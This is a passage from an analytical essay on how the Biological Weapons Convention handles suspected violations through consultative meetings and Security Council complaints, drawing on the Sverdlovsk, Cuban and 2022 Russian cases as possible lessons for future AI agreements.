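# Consultation and Security Council complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention as models for AI disputes

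## What Articles V and VI provide

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now binds about 185 states. It has no inspectors. A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI.

An agreement between states to restrict artificial intelligence would need its own procedure for handling suspected violations, including who decides whether a state has broken the agreement and on what evidence. The BWC's negotiators left much of this open, and states have worked with the result for half a century. The literature on Articles V and VI concerns biological disarmament, so any lessons for AI are inferences, and weaker ones where the two technologies differ.

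### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article I, states parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, justifies both the kind and the amount. The treaty lists no forbidden organisms and sets no maximum amounts. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine acts lawfully, and a laboratory that grows the same strain in the same equipment to fill a bomb does not. A visitor who found the culture would still have to work out what it was for. (AI has a version of this difficulty, since the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one.)

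Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and compare the result with a facility's records. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that this method fails for biological weapons because living agents occur in nature and reproduce, and because the equipment and know-how are spread across many branches of science. The United Kingdom, which wrote the first drafts of the treaty, said as early as 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible, and its 1969 draft offered substitutes. The United States and the Soviet Union then greatly weakened these substitutes, and Articles V and VI are among the four that survived.

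States later tried to add inspections. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a compromise protocol (a supplementary treaty) that Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who chaired the negotiations, proposed in April 2001. It included compulsory declarations, procedures for clarifying them and visits to randomly selected sites. *The biomedical community and the biological and toxin weapons convention* (Whitby and Dando, 2001) reports that the United States was the only negotiating state to reject the text, after six and a half years of work, arguing that the measures would not stop the spread of biological weapons.

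A newer working group has put compliance and verification back on the agenda, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its report by consensus, which means that a single state can block the report by objecting.

### The two sentences of Article V

In the first sentence of Article V, states parties "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" that arise over the treaty's objective or its application. The word "undertake" creates a duty, so a state that refused to talk at all would arguably be in breach. But the sentence sets no standard for an adequate answer, and it does not require states to open laboratories or hand over records. The phrase "any problems" covers a wide range of matters. Zanders (2023) notes in *The Biological and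 Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that a state can raise a matter under this article without implying that anyone has broken the treaty.

Under the second sentence of Article V, states may also consult and cooperate through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations". Zanders traces the wording to Article III of the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. Paragraph 5 of that article allows any state party to carry out verification by its own means, with another party's help, or through the same UN procedures. The BWC's negotiators kept the phrase about UN procedures but applied it to "consultation and cooperation" instead of "verification", and they dropped the options of verifying alone or with another party's help.

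The scope of the UN phrase has never been quite clear. Jozef Goldblat, an expert on international law, argued in the *SIPRI Yearbook 1972* that it could not mean the Security Council, because any UN member can already bring a threat to peace before the Council and the BWC gives the Council its role in later articles. He thought it was uncertain what role other UN bodies might play unless they received a specific mandate. States parties have since read the phrase more broadly, and in 1991 they counted an Article VI complaint among the UN procedures open to them.

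Goldblat, whom Zanders quotes, raised a more damaging objection. He argued that direct consultation is "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations", who would talk anyway, and inoperative between countries at war or otherwise unwilling to cooperate. The objection is hard to answer for private talks between two governments, but it does not cover rivals who are not fighting each other and who care what third states think of them. A meeting open to every state party might help in those cases, and the states parties later created one.

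### How the review conferences built the consultative meeting

About every five years the states parties hold a review conference, where they examine how the treaty is working and agree on how to apply it. These agreements supplement the treaty's text without amending it.

At the first conference, in 1980, Sweden proposed a consultative committee that would have separated early fact-finding from the politics of the Security Council. The conference accepted part of this, recognising that any state party could request a consultative meeting at expert level, open to all the others. In 1986 the second conference confirmed that right and acknowledged that any state party could request specialised assistance without the risk of a Security Council veto (UNIDIR, *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, 2022).

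The Third BWC Review Conference set the timetable in 1991, and its *Final Document* (1992) records it. A state party sends its request to the depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers: Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. They must inform all states parties immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to discuss arrangements. The formal consultative meeting must convene within 60 days of the request. The request needs no support from another state, and the depositaries have no stated power to refuse it, which matters because one of them may be the accused.

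Once convened, the meeting may consider the problem, suggest ways of clarifying it with the help of technical experts, and start a procedure within the UN. The 1991 conference added that states parties should cooperate with the meeting and give a "specific, timely response" to any allegation against them. The conference did not create a panel of experts, say who should chair the meeting, or give the meeting an express power to declare that a state had broken the treaty.

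The 1991 document's only provision on decisions is that the meeting shall follow rule 28 of the review conference's rules of procedure. *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* contains a version of that rule, apparently from the 1996 conference. A simple majority decides procedural questions. On matters of substance, delegates must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If the matter still comes up for a vote, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and keeps looking for agreement. The conference then votes, and a proposal passes if two-thirds of the states present and voting support it and those supporters are also a majority of all the states taking part. Abstentions do not count as votes. With 90 states taking part, 46 votes in favour would therefore carry a proposal if no more than 23 states voted against it.

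A vote is possible in principle, and the accused state has one vote and no veto. Zanders, however, writing about the first formal consultative meeting, held in 1997, treats a consensus that included both the accuser and the accused as a requirement for resolving the dispute. That is stricter than rule 28, but it roughly matches practice, since neither that meeting nor the only other one, in 2022, reached an agreed finding. Delegates might hesitate to vote because a two-thirds majority could put an opinion on record but could not make the losing side accept it or send anyone to inspect a laboratory.

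Whatever the voting rule, participants in the meeting need facts, and the treaty's regular reporting provides few. Since the 1986 conference, states parties have agreed to exchange yearly reports known as confidence-building measures. The 1991 conference expanded the forms, which cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. Reports are due by 15 April and describe the previous calendar year. In 2022, by Zanders's count, 99 of 184 states parties submitted one. No body is responsible for analysing the reports collectively, and outsiders can read one only if the state that wrote it agrees to publication. A government with enough analysts can compare a rival's reports with its own intelligence and ask questions, but smaller states mostly have to accept the reports as submitted.

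### Article VI and the Security Council

Article VI applies when a state party "finds" that another is acting in breach of its obligations. A state can raise a doubt under Article V, but to use Article VI it must already have concluded that there is a breach, before any international body has looked into the case. Its complaint should also include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", though the article does not say how strong the evidence must be. With no inspectorate to collect it, the complainant has to rely on what its own agencies, its allies or defectors can supply, which favours states with large intelligence services.

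Article VI requires states parties to cooperate in any investigation that the Security Council "may initiate", but it does not require the Council to initiate one. In 1991 the review conference invited the Council to consider complaints immediately and to tell every state party the results of any investigation, but an invitation from a treaty's members does not bind the Council. The duty to cooperate is the firmest obligation that either article places on the accused state, and it begins only after the Council has acted.

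The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to make a substantive decision, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision by voting against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on some of these votes, but the Council has rarely applied this rule.

The British draft of 1969 would have sent complaints about the use of biological weapons to the UN Secretary-General, who would have investigated them and reported to the Security Council. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union removed this role and much else in private talks from April to August 1971. He attributes this to haste, as President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted the treaty finished so that they could conclude their nuclear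 arms talks with the Soviet Union.

A group of neutral and non-aligned states, led on this point by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, tried to keep the veto from blocking investigations. The Charter allows no veto on procedural matters, so they wanted the Council to treat the opening of a fact-finding investigation as procedural. Permanent members could then have used the veto only at a later stage, after the facts had been established. The opposing "chain-of-events" argument holds that an investigation may set off a sequence ending in enforcement, so the veto must apply from the first step. Another suggestion during the negotiations was that the five permanent members commit to waiving the veto on decisions to investigate. The sponsors withdrew their amendments, and in December 1971 the UN General Assembly commended the treaty with neither proposal included in Article VI.

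Sims calls the outcome an "avoidable inequality of obligation", because a permanent member can shield itself and its friends while every other state party is exposed. The inequality is real, but whether it was avoidable is harder to say. The two governments that wrote the final text also had the most to lose from a stronger article, and a biological weapons treaty without them would have been worth little.

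One way around the veto opened in 1988, when the Security Council encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any UN member of the possible use of chemical or biological weapons. In 1991 the BWC's states parties agreed to cooperate fully with such investigations. The mechanism covers only use, so a state that suspects a hidden weapons programme, but not an attack, still has only Articles V and VI.

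### The two routes in order

The consultation route under Article V runs as follows:

1. The worried state may raise the matter privately with the state it suspects. The 1991 procedure permits this step but does not require it.
2. It asks a depositary to convene a formal consultative meeting.
3. The depositaries notify all states parties and hold the informal meeting, by day 30.
4. The formal meeting opens by day 60. Both sides can put their case, and other states can respond.
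5. The meeting tries to agree on a conclusion or a next step, such as expert help or a UN procedure. If consensus fails, rule 28 permits a vote after the 48-hour delay.

For a complaint under Article VI, the order is:

1. A state party concludes that another is in breach and assembles its evidence. It need not have gone through Article V first, although the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) urges states to use the consultation procedures "as a rule".
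2. It lodges the complaint with the Security Council.
3. The Council decides whether to investigate. A permanent member can veto the investigation here, and the treaty sets no deadline for the decision.
4. If an investigation goes ahead, every state party must cooperate with it, including the accused.
5. The Council considers the results and whether to do anything about them, and the veto applies again.

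## Three accusations and two consultative meetings

States parties have taken two disputes to a formal consultative meeting, one in 1997 and one in 2022. Neither concerned the gravest known breach of the treaty, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. The United States suspected that breach from 1980 and pursued it through ordinary diplomacy.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city closed to foreigners. An émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October and added a few months later that an explosion at a military site had released spores into the air. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination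 trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

The US embassy in Moscow raised the matter on 17 March 1980, four days before the BWC's first review conference closed in Geneva. The Soviet Foreign Ministry answered on 20 March, and the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains a translation. The ministry said that an ordinary outbreak of anthrax had occurred among animals, and that people had fallen ill after eating meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. It added that this had no bearing on the treaty, so the United States had no basis for asking. That position was convenient because the duty to consult covers problems connected with the treaty, and the accused state was deciding for itself that this problem was not.

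The tainted-meat story fit some of the facts. Anthrax was endemic in the region, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence, and he doubted the agency's view that spores had escaped from Compound 19. Other scientists pointed out that spores might have leaked from defensive research, which the treaty allows, so a leak alone would not have proved a breach.

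American diplomats were still asking about the Sverdlovsk outbreak eight years later. By then states parties had agreed to exchange data on their biological facilities, and the Soviet Union had declared a military microbiology institute with premises in Sverdlovsk, describing its work as biological defence (US State Department, 1988). According to a second cable (US State Department, 1988), the Soviet reply to a request for more information about the outbreak included a complaint that the United States was behind with its own data. In 1989 the US State Department was again seeking "further clarification" about the facility. Soviet scientists had meanwhile presented autopsy data in three American cities, and Meselson had called their explanation "completely plausible".

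The government's answer changed under Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979. He told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusation was correct, and he repeated the admission publicly in May. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the team's 1994 study in Science, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

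Even this did not settle the dispute. Meselson put the release at no more than a gram, which a defensive laboratory might have held, while US intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. In 1998 a Russian general again denied the accident, telling a newspaper that his own computer analysis suggested sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

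We can only infer why the United States never asked for a formal meeting. It could not have done so in mid-March 1980, because the review conference then sitting in Geneva had yet to recognise the right to one. The timetable for such meetings dates from September 1991, five months before Yeltsin's admission. Between those dates Washington could have tried, but its best evidence was secret, a prominent American scientist disputed it, and a meeting in Geneva had no power to open a closed city. Public accusation was easier, and the Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk part of a broader charge that also included "yellow rain", a toxin that Soviet allies had supposedly used in Southeast Asia. The yellow rain claim later turned out to be unsubstantiated, which probably made the true claim about Sverdlovsk less credible. UNIDIR counts the American approaches over Sverdlovsk as an early bilateral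 use of Article V, with "limited success".

### Cuba, 1997

On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying aircraft flew over Cuba with permission. It was on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman and then to Colombia, where it was to destroy drug crops. A Cuban pilot saw it release a cloud. In December officials in the province of Matanzas found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that feeds on vegetable crops, and Cuba concluded that the aircraft had dropped it.

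The infestation was real and serious. *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a notice from the European plant-health organisation EPPO, estimates that the insect had reached 9,000 hectares of fruit and vegetables. EPPO dates the first finding to March 1997, three months later than Cuba does. It may have used the notification date, since its information came from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which Cuba notified that March.

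Cuba used the available channels in order, first asking the United States for an explanation on 26 December. The United States replied on 2 February 1997 that its pilot had used a smoke generator to mark his position for a Cuban aircraft flying below. Green Left's *US wages biological war on Cuba* reports that the Cuban pilot, who had once flown spraying aircraft, insisted that it was not smoke. The article, from a newspaper that took Cuba's side, also mentions that the insect was already present in Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, so wind or traded plants might instead have carried it to Cuba.

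In April Cuba sent its accusation to the UN Secretary-General, and the State Department called it "deliberate disinformation". Cuba's *Lettre datée du 26 juin 1997, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1997) enclosed a technical critique of the American account of the flight. On 30 June Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene a formal consultative meeting.

About 80 states parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, with Ian Soutar of the United Kingdom in the chair. Some doubted that the treaty covered insects, but they let Cuba make its case without settling the point. The two sides had only the first day to argue. Zanders reports that Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions and that the United States opposed this, saying it had already supplied the facts. The meeting did nothing further about the request. Schlein (1997), in *Cuba / US Biological*, reported for Voice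 of America that Soutar said afterwards that the flight and the infestation had clearly taken place, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them. The head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, told her that nobody had challenged the information his side presented.

According to the meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some delegates thought it had run out of time with matters unresolved, while others thought that simply holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. If the second group was right, Article V requires very little of an accused state beyond attending and replying. As a compromise, the meeting gave states a month to send written observations, including from their own technical experts, and asked Soutar and his six vice-chairs to resolve what they could by the end of the year.

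Twelve states sent observations. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all states parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing, among other reasons, the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. He added that the experience showed the need for an effective protocol, which other diplomats were then negotiating. Neither Cuba nor the United States pursued the matter further.

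Some of the technical questions could have been tested. As Zanders points out, the United States could have sought independent DNA analysis of the insects to find out where they came from. A match with thrips from Jamaica or Haiti would have made natural spread much more likely, although someone could still have collected the insects there. Because Cuba was alleging the use of a biological weapon, it could have asked the Secretary-General to investigate, but it did not. It also does not seem to have pressed the United States to show that the aircraft's equipment could not have dispersed live insects. Each government may have preferred to leave the question open rather than risk an unfavorable result, but this is speculation.

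### Russia, 2022

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States began paying to secure former Soviet weapons sites and find peaceful work for their scientists. In 2005 its Defense Department signed an agreement with Ukraine's Health Ministry to keep dangerous pathogens and expertise from people who might misuse them. Russia had also been a partner in this kind of work, but ended its cooperation in 2014. By then it had been spreading stories about American germ laboratories in neighbouring countries for several years. Zanders thinks this campaign probably began in Georgia in 2008.

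Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 March its Defence Ministry said it had found traces of a Pentagon-financed military biological programme there. Russia took this charge to the Security Council three times by mid-May. UN officials replied that they knew of no such programme, and in March one reminded the Council that the BWC had a procedure for such concerns, the consultative meeting.

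Russia's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022), one of its papers for that meeting, cites the 2005 agreement, which lets the United States request strains of dangerous pathogens collected in Ukraine. Russia argues that requesting strains because they were unusually virulent or resistant to antibiotics would create the legal conditions for a forbidden stockpile. The agreement also lets the parties restrict access to results, which Russia argues would make violations easier. The paper names American contractors and their projects, which included surveys of tick-borne encephalitis and hantaviruses. It also quotes a 2015 memo in which the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service worried about foreigners gaining access to Ukrainian laboratories. Russia concludes from all this that research had violated the treaty.

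The conclusion does not follow, because the BWC's prohibition depends on purpose and quantity, while Russia's evidence in this paper concerns money, access and confidentiality. The paper does not identify any stock of an agent that lacked a peaceful justification, though a suspicious reader might reasonably ask one of the two questions at its end, which is why strains should go to the United States. Many of the supposedly secret documents that Russia circulated had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv.

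Russia and the United States hardly consulted before the meeting. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a note with attached documents and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States answered on the tenth day that the documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", requested legible copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested the formal meeting. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that the Americans also complained that the note contained assertions instead of questions. Russia had already been making the accusation in public for more than three months, and waiting for better copies would have delayed it by a few weeks.

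An informal meeting on 27 July settled the arrangements, according to UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office. The formal meeting opened with a brief procedural session on 26 August, 58 days after the request and just inside the 60-day limit. The substantive work ran from 5 to 9 September. Only states parties and signatories could attend. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 states parties, fewer than half of the total, and one signatory, Syria. There was no broadcast or summary record, but states could publish their own papers. More than 70 are available, so outsiders can follow the 2022 dispute far better than the Cuban one.

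Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* identifies four issues on which Russia concentrated: an American patent with possible uses in biological warfare, the collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could supposedly spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and the American funding. The United States and Ukraine replied with statements and technical briefings. The United States argued, for instance, that a patent only lets its owner stop other people from using an invention and gives nobody permission to build it. When accused of trying to turn migratory birds into weapons, it said that the projects in question tracked avian flu.

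Three groups of opinion emerged among the other states that took a position:

- Forty-two states rejected the accusation. Most of them did so through a single European Union statement that covered 35 states parties. Norway said it had heard or read nothing that came close to substantiating the charge.
- Eight states backed Russia's use of the procedure and thought that the United States and Ukraine still had questions to answer. China went furthest and added a list of its own. Cuba was in this group, and so was Iran, though only half-heartedly.
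- Twelve states neither supported nor rejected the accusation. They spoke up for the treaty and for consultation, and most wanted a way to verify compliance. South Africa and Chile hinted that Russia was misusing the procedure.

Another 25 states attended without publishing a view. On Lentzos's reading, only Russia alleged a violation, and even its supporters stopped short of doing so. The meeting's report nevertheless says only that delegates reached no consensus on the outcome. It also welcomes the efforts of all three governments to clarify their positions, in nearly the same words that the 1997 report used about Cuba and the United States.

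A vote might have produced a firmer result. Of the 89 states parties present, 44 rejected the accusation, counting the United States and Ukraine. Under rule 28, in the 1996 version, a proposal rejecting it would have needed at least 45 votes in favour and two-thirds of the votes cast. With one more supporter, the proposal would have passed if no more than 22 states voted against it. Russia and its eight backers were well short of 22, so the result would have depended on most of the uncommitted states abstaining. The final report mentions no vote. States may have been wary of setting a precedent, because a majority could later use the same procedure to condemn a state.

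Russia's conduct suggests it was not looking for answers. Its delegation kept raising new allegations while the United States and Ukraine were responding to the ones they had received in advance. On the first day of the September session, delegates discovered that Russia was already gathering co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome. Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, says that it did so before the American and Ukrainian presentations had begun. Belarus presented the statement on the final day, with Russia, China, Cuba, Syria and three others as co-sponsors. A diplomat told Zanders that Russia's main aims were to justify the war and to put its opponents on the defensive.

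The US State Department, through its spokesman Price, declared that the meeting had exposed Russia's disinformation. Politically this is a fair reading, since Russia persuaded no other government to allege a violation. The head of the Russian delegation said that "the overwhelming majority" of his country's claims had gone unanswered and that it would have to go beyond consultation. In October, Russia complained to the Security Council. The more cautious states thought that a verification procedure would have resolved such questions, though it is doubtful that one would have satisfied Russia.

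Under the consensus rule, Russia could block any conclusion that cleared the United States and Ukraine, then cite the lack of agreement as proof that its questions were still open. It made this argument in August 2023 at a meeting of the working group on strengthening the treaty. When the chair objected that the subject was not on the agenda, Russia submitted its questions as a working paper. The next day it added that a state party may start Article V proceedings as often as it likes.

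### What inspectors would have changed

Neither meeting could send anyone to collect evidence, so neither could establish whether the accused state had violated the convention. Both the procedure and the accusations contributed to this failure, and one way to separate their effects is to consider what inspectors with a right of access would have achieved in each case.

Inspection powers would probably have changed the outcome at Sverdlovsk. Meselson's team had no legal powers and arrived 13 years after the outbreak, yet it established the source from interviews, autopsy material and weather records once the Russian government let it in. The American accusation was basically sound, but the United States lacked access to Sverdlovsk. Inspectors in 1980 might still have struggled to show that the facility was making weapons, especially if the Soviet authorities had had time to clean it.

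Access mattered less in the Cuban case because the insects were in Cuba, which could have given samples to a foreign laboratory without American consent. The accusation was weak because it relied on a flight and an infestation about two months apart, with nothing to connect them. An investigator might have been unable to prove that the aircraft had not released the insects, but could have told the states parties that the evidence did not support the charge. In 1997 no one was responsible for making that assessment, so an unsupported accusation ended in the same official uncertainty as a strong one might have.

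So few states supported Russia's accusation about Ukraine because it was weak. Russia lost little when the accusation failed, because the procedure let it add charges as it went along, block an adverse finding and reserve the right to start again. Inspectors would probably not have satisfied Russia, which has rejected international findings on chemical attacks in Syria. But they would have given the cautious and silent states evidence besides the word of the accuser and the accused.

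Requiring solid evidence before a state can call a meeting might have stopped Russia in 2022, but it might also have stopped the United States in 1980, when the US case consisted of émigré reports and intelligence that it was unwilling to publish.

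## Russia's 2022 complaint to the Security Council

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October 2022 in a letter to the president of the Security Council, with a dossier of about 310 pages. This is the only time a state has used Article VI. The consultative meeting in September had ended without an agreed finding, and Russia argued that the United States and Ukraine had still not given the "necessary explanations". Russia had already called four formal Council meetings on the accusation that year, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work.

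### An investigation by the Council's own members

Russia sent a draft resolution with its letter. According to the United Nations' press summary of the vote, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), the resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate the complaint. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the two accused, would both have had seats. Ukraine, the other accused state, was not on the Council in 2022 and would not have had a seat. The commission would have had to report, with recommendations, by 30 November and then present its results to the BWC's ninth review conference, which opened that week.

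The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence. The commission's members would have been governments, several of which had already declared the accusation true or false. Russia held negotiations on 26 and 31 October. Some Council members asked it to define the commission's mandate and structure, because the first investigation under Article VI would serve as a model for later ones. Russia put the draft to a vote unchanged.

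The Council voted on 2 November in a 42-minute meeting. Russia and China voted in favour; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; and all ten elected members abstained.

The three votes against Russia's draft were not vetoes. Security Council Report explains that a permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft gets the nine votes it needs. Russia's draft got two. If seven of the ten elected members had also voted for it, the three Western permanent members could have vetoed it.

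### Why the elected members abstained

Several elected members rejected the complaint outright, even though they abstained in the vote. Norway's deputy representative, Heimerback (2022), in *SC*, told the Council that her government had studied the annexed documents and found mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. If anything, she said, the documents suggested that the American work in Ukraine had a peaceful purpose. Norway abstained to protect "future good faith requests under Article Six", presumably because it feared that a vote against would look like opposition to the procedure itself. Heimerback also objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint.

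Mexico said that Article VI requires evidence from the accuser and that Russia had not supplied it. It added that 28 days was too short to set up such a commission and receive its report. Ireland, Albania and Brazil also found the evidence insufficient. The United Arab Emirates was more concerned about precedent and wanted broad agreement on what should trigger Article VI and how an investigation should run.

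India abstained without judging the evidence. India said in its explanation of vote, *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (2022), that the parties concerned should handle such matters through consultation and cooperation, and that nobody should undermine peaceful biological work. Gabon had called for an impartial inquiry a week earlier, but it also abstained and did not speak at the vote.

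Some of these members in effect proposed a standard of proof, which the treaty lacks. Norway looked for "probable cause", and Ghana for a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer. Either test would screen out weak complaints, but a state often wants an investigation because it cannot get the evidence on its own. China argued along these lines, saying that a fair investigation could address concerns about compliance. The argument has less force in Russia's case, because Russia already had documents that it said it had obtained in Ukraine and had just spent a week in Geneva questioning the other side. France's ambassador noted that Russia, by its own account, had nothing new to add.

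### Where the veto applies

The UN Charter gives the Security Council no specific power to police arms-control treaties, so the Council has to handle a complaint under its general powers. In practice, it first decides whether to investigate. Article 34, part of Chapter VI on the peaceful settlement of disputes, allows it to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause one, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. The article does not require an existing threat. After establishing the facts, the Council decides whether to act. To impose sanctions, it must first find a threat to peace and then act under Chapter VII.

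The voting rules differ between these decisions:

| Decision | Can a permanent member veto it? | Must a party to the dispute abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the complaint on the agenda | No | No |
| Open an investigation under Chapter VI | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend a settlement under Chapter VI | Yes | Yes |
| Order sanctions under Chapter VII | Yes | No |

Russia's draft fits the second row. In it, Russia did not mention a threat to peace or use the other language typical of Chapter VII, and avoided linking the complaint to the war. The Council can open investigations under Chapter VII, and has done so over grave human rights abuses, but nothing in the draft suggested that kind of investigation.

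Zanders, a biological weapons specialist, treats the vote of 2 November as procedural. If he is right, no permanent member could have vetoed the investigation, and the Council already works as Alva Myrdal and the neutral states wanted in 1971. But lawyers who write on the Charter generally hold that a decision to investigate is substantive whatever the context, and Security Council Report also applied the rule for substantive decisions to Russia's draft. The lawyers' view is stronger because it reflects how the Council has long operated. The vote itself cannot settle the question, because procedural and substantive decisions both need nine votes.

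### The duty to abstain

On the usual reading, then, an accused permanent member could veto an investigation of itself unless the obligatory abstention rule has some force. This rule, which is the basis for the "yes" in the last column of the table, comes from Article 27(3) of the Charter, which provides that in decisions under Chapter VI "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting".

The rule was a compromise between the countries that founded the UN. The United States and the United Kingdom argued that no state should judge its own case, even when the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union wanted no limits on the veto. They agreed that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement.

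Members at first took the rule seriously, abstaining in about a dozen cases between 1946 and 1960. The United Kingdom abstained in 1947 over its dispute with Albania about the Corfu Channel. India and Pakistan abstained in the early 1950s, as elected members, when the Council voted on the conflict between them. In 1960 Argentina abstained on a resolution criticising Israel for abducting Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Since then only the United States has cited the rule when abstaining. It did so in 1978, when the Council criticised it for admitting the Rhodesian leader Ian Smith, and it claimed only to be acting in the rule's "spirit".

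Security Council members now routinely vote on their own disputes. In 2014 Russia vetoed a resolution on its annexation of Crimea. Nobody challenged its right to vote, although the text referred to a dispute and used the language of peaceful settlement. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, only Norway objected, and only after the vote. Under a 1976 ruling by the Council's president, members must challenge a state's right to vote before the vote takes place, so Norway's objection came too late. Russia and the United States later both voted on the BWC complaint.

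One could argue that a rule ignored for this long has lapsed. States can change what a treaty means by consistently applying it differently, and the Council has done this with another part of the same article. The Charter seems to require every permanent member to vote in favour of a substantive resolution, but the Council has always let a resolution pass when one abstains. In 1971 the International Court of Justice upheld that practice because UN members had generally accepted it.

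States have not accepted that the duty to abstain can be neglected. Libya protested in 1992 when the United States and the United Kingdom voted on a resolution about the Lockerbie bombing. Australia, Ukraine, Germany and the five Nordic countries have called for the Council to respect the rule or accused Russia of breaking it. The rule is dormant, but most legal scholars who have studied the question recently conclude that it still binds.

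Waking it would be difficult because of what diplomats call the double veto. Suppose a state complains that a permanent member has a secret weapons programme, and an elected member asks the accused to abstain:

1. The accused replies that there is no dispute, or that it is not a party to one. According to the same 1971 opinion, the Council must determine both points before the rule applies.
2. The Council must then decide whether that determination is procedural or substantive. By long practice, this preliminary vote is open to the veto.
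3. The accused vetoes the proposal to treat the determination as procedural.
4. The determination is now a substantive matter, so the accused can veto that as well. It is then free to vote on the investigation.

The international lawyer Andreas Zimmermann argues that the double veto cannot extend this far, because permanent members' duty to abstain would otherwise be meaningless. His argument is logically strong, but the Council has never formally voted on any of these preliminary questions. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen wrote in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the rule is illegal and must not be counted. To apply his view, the Council would have to declare a resolution adopted over a permanent member's objection. The other permanent members would have to agree, knowing that the Council could later disregard their own votes in the same way.

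In November 2022, the United States had a low-risk opportunity to revive the abstention rule in Article 27(3). Russia's draft was certain to fail, so the Americans could have abstained, cited the rule and urged Russia to abstain too. They voted against the draft instead. They may have been thinking of future disputes in which other members would ask them to abstain.

Even if it worked perfectly, a rule requiring parties to a dispute to abstain would leave the other permanent members free to use their vetoes. Had Russia and the United States both abstained in 2022, the draft would have needed nine votes from the other 13 members, and France or the United Kingdom could still have vetoed it. A permanent member with one reliable ally among the other four would therefore be almost as safe from investigation as it is now. The rule would help most against a permanent member that the other four were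 all willing to see investigated. It would not apply at the second stage, so a permanent member found to have broken the treaty could lawfully veto sanctions against itself.

### Out of the members' hands

A complaint under Article VI also moves the dispute to a different set of states. The 89 states parties that had heard the arguments in Geneva had no say in the Council's decision in November unless they were Council members. Article VI does not require the Council to consult the others, explain its decision or consider what was said at the consultative meeting. Some members chose to draw on the September meeting.

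The treaty also does not provide for the states parties to take a dispute up again if the Council declines to investigate, or investigates and then cannot agree on a response. In 1991 they asked the Council to share the results of any investigation, but that request has no effect if the Council does not investigate. Russia's draft would have partly filled this gap by sending the commission's findings to the review conference.

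After the vote, Russia said it would keep pursuing the matter within the BWC. Mexico found the evidence lacking but called the coming review conference an ideal forum for Russia's comments. Russia raised its claims there in December 2022, but the conference's final document does not mention them. Russia had by then taken the accusation to three international meetings in four months, yet no body had ruled on it, and Ukraine and the United States had no procedure for clearing their names.

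### The working group

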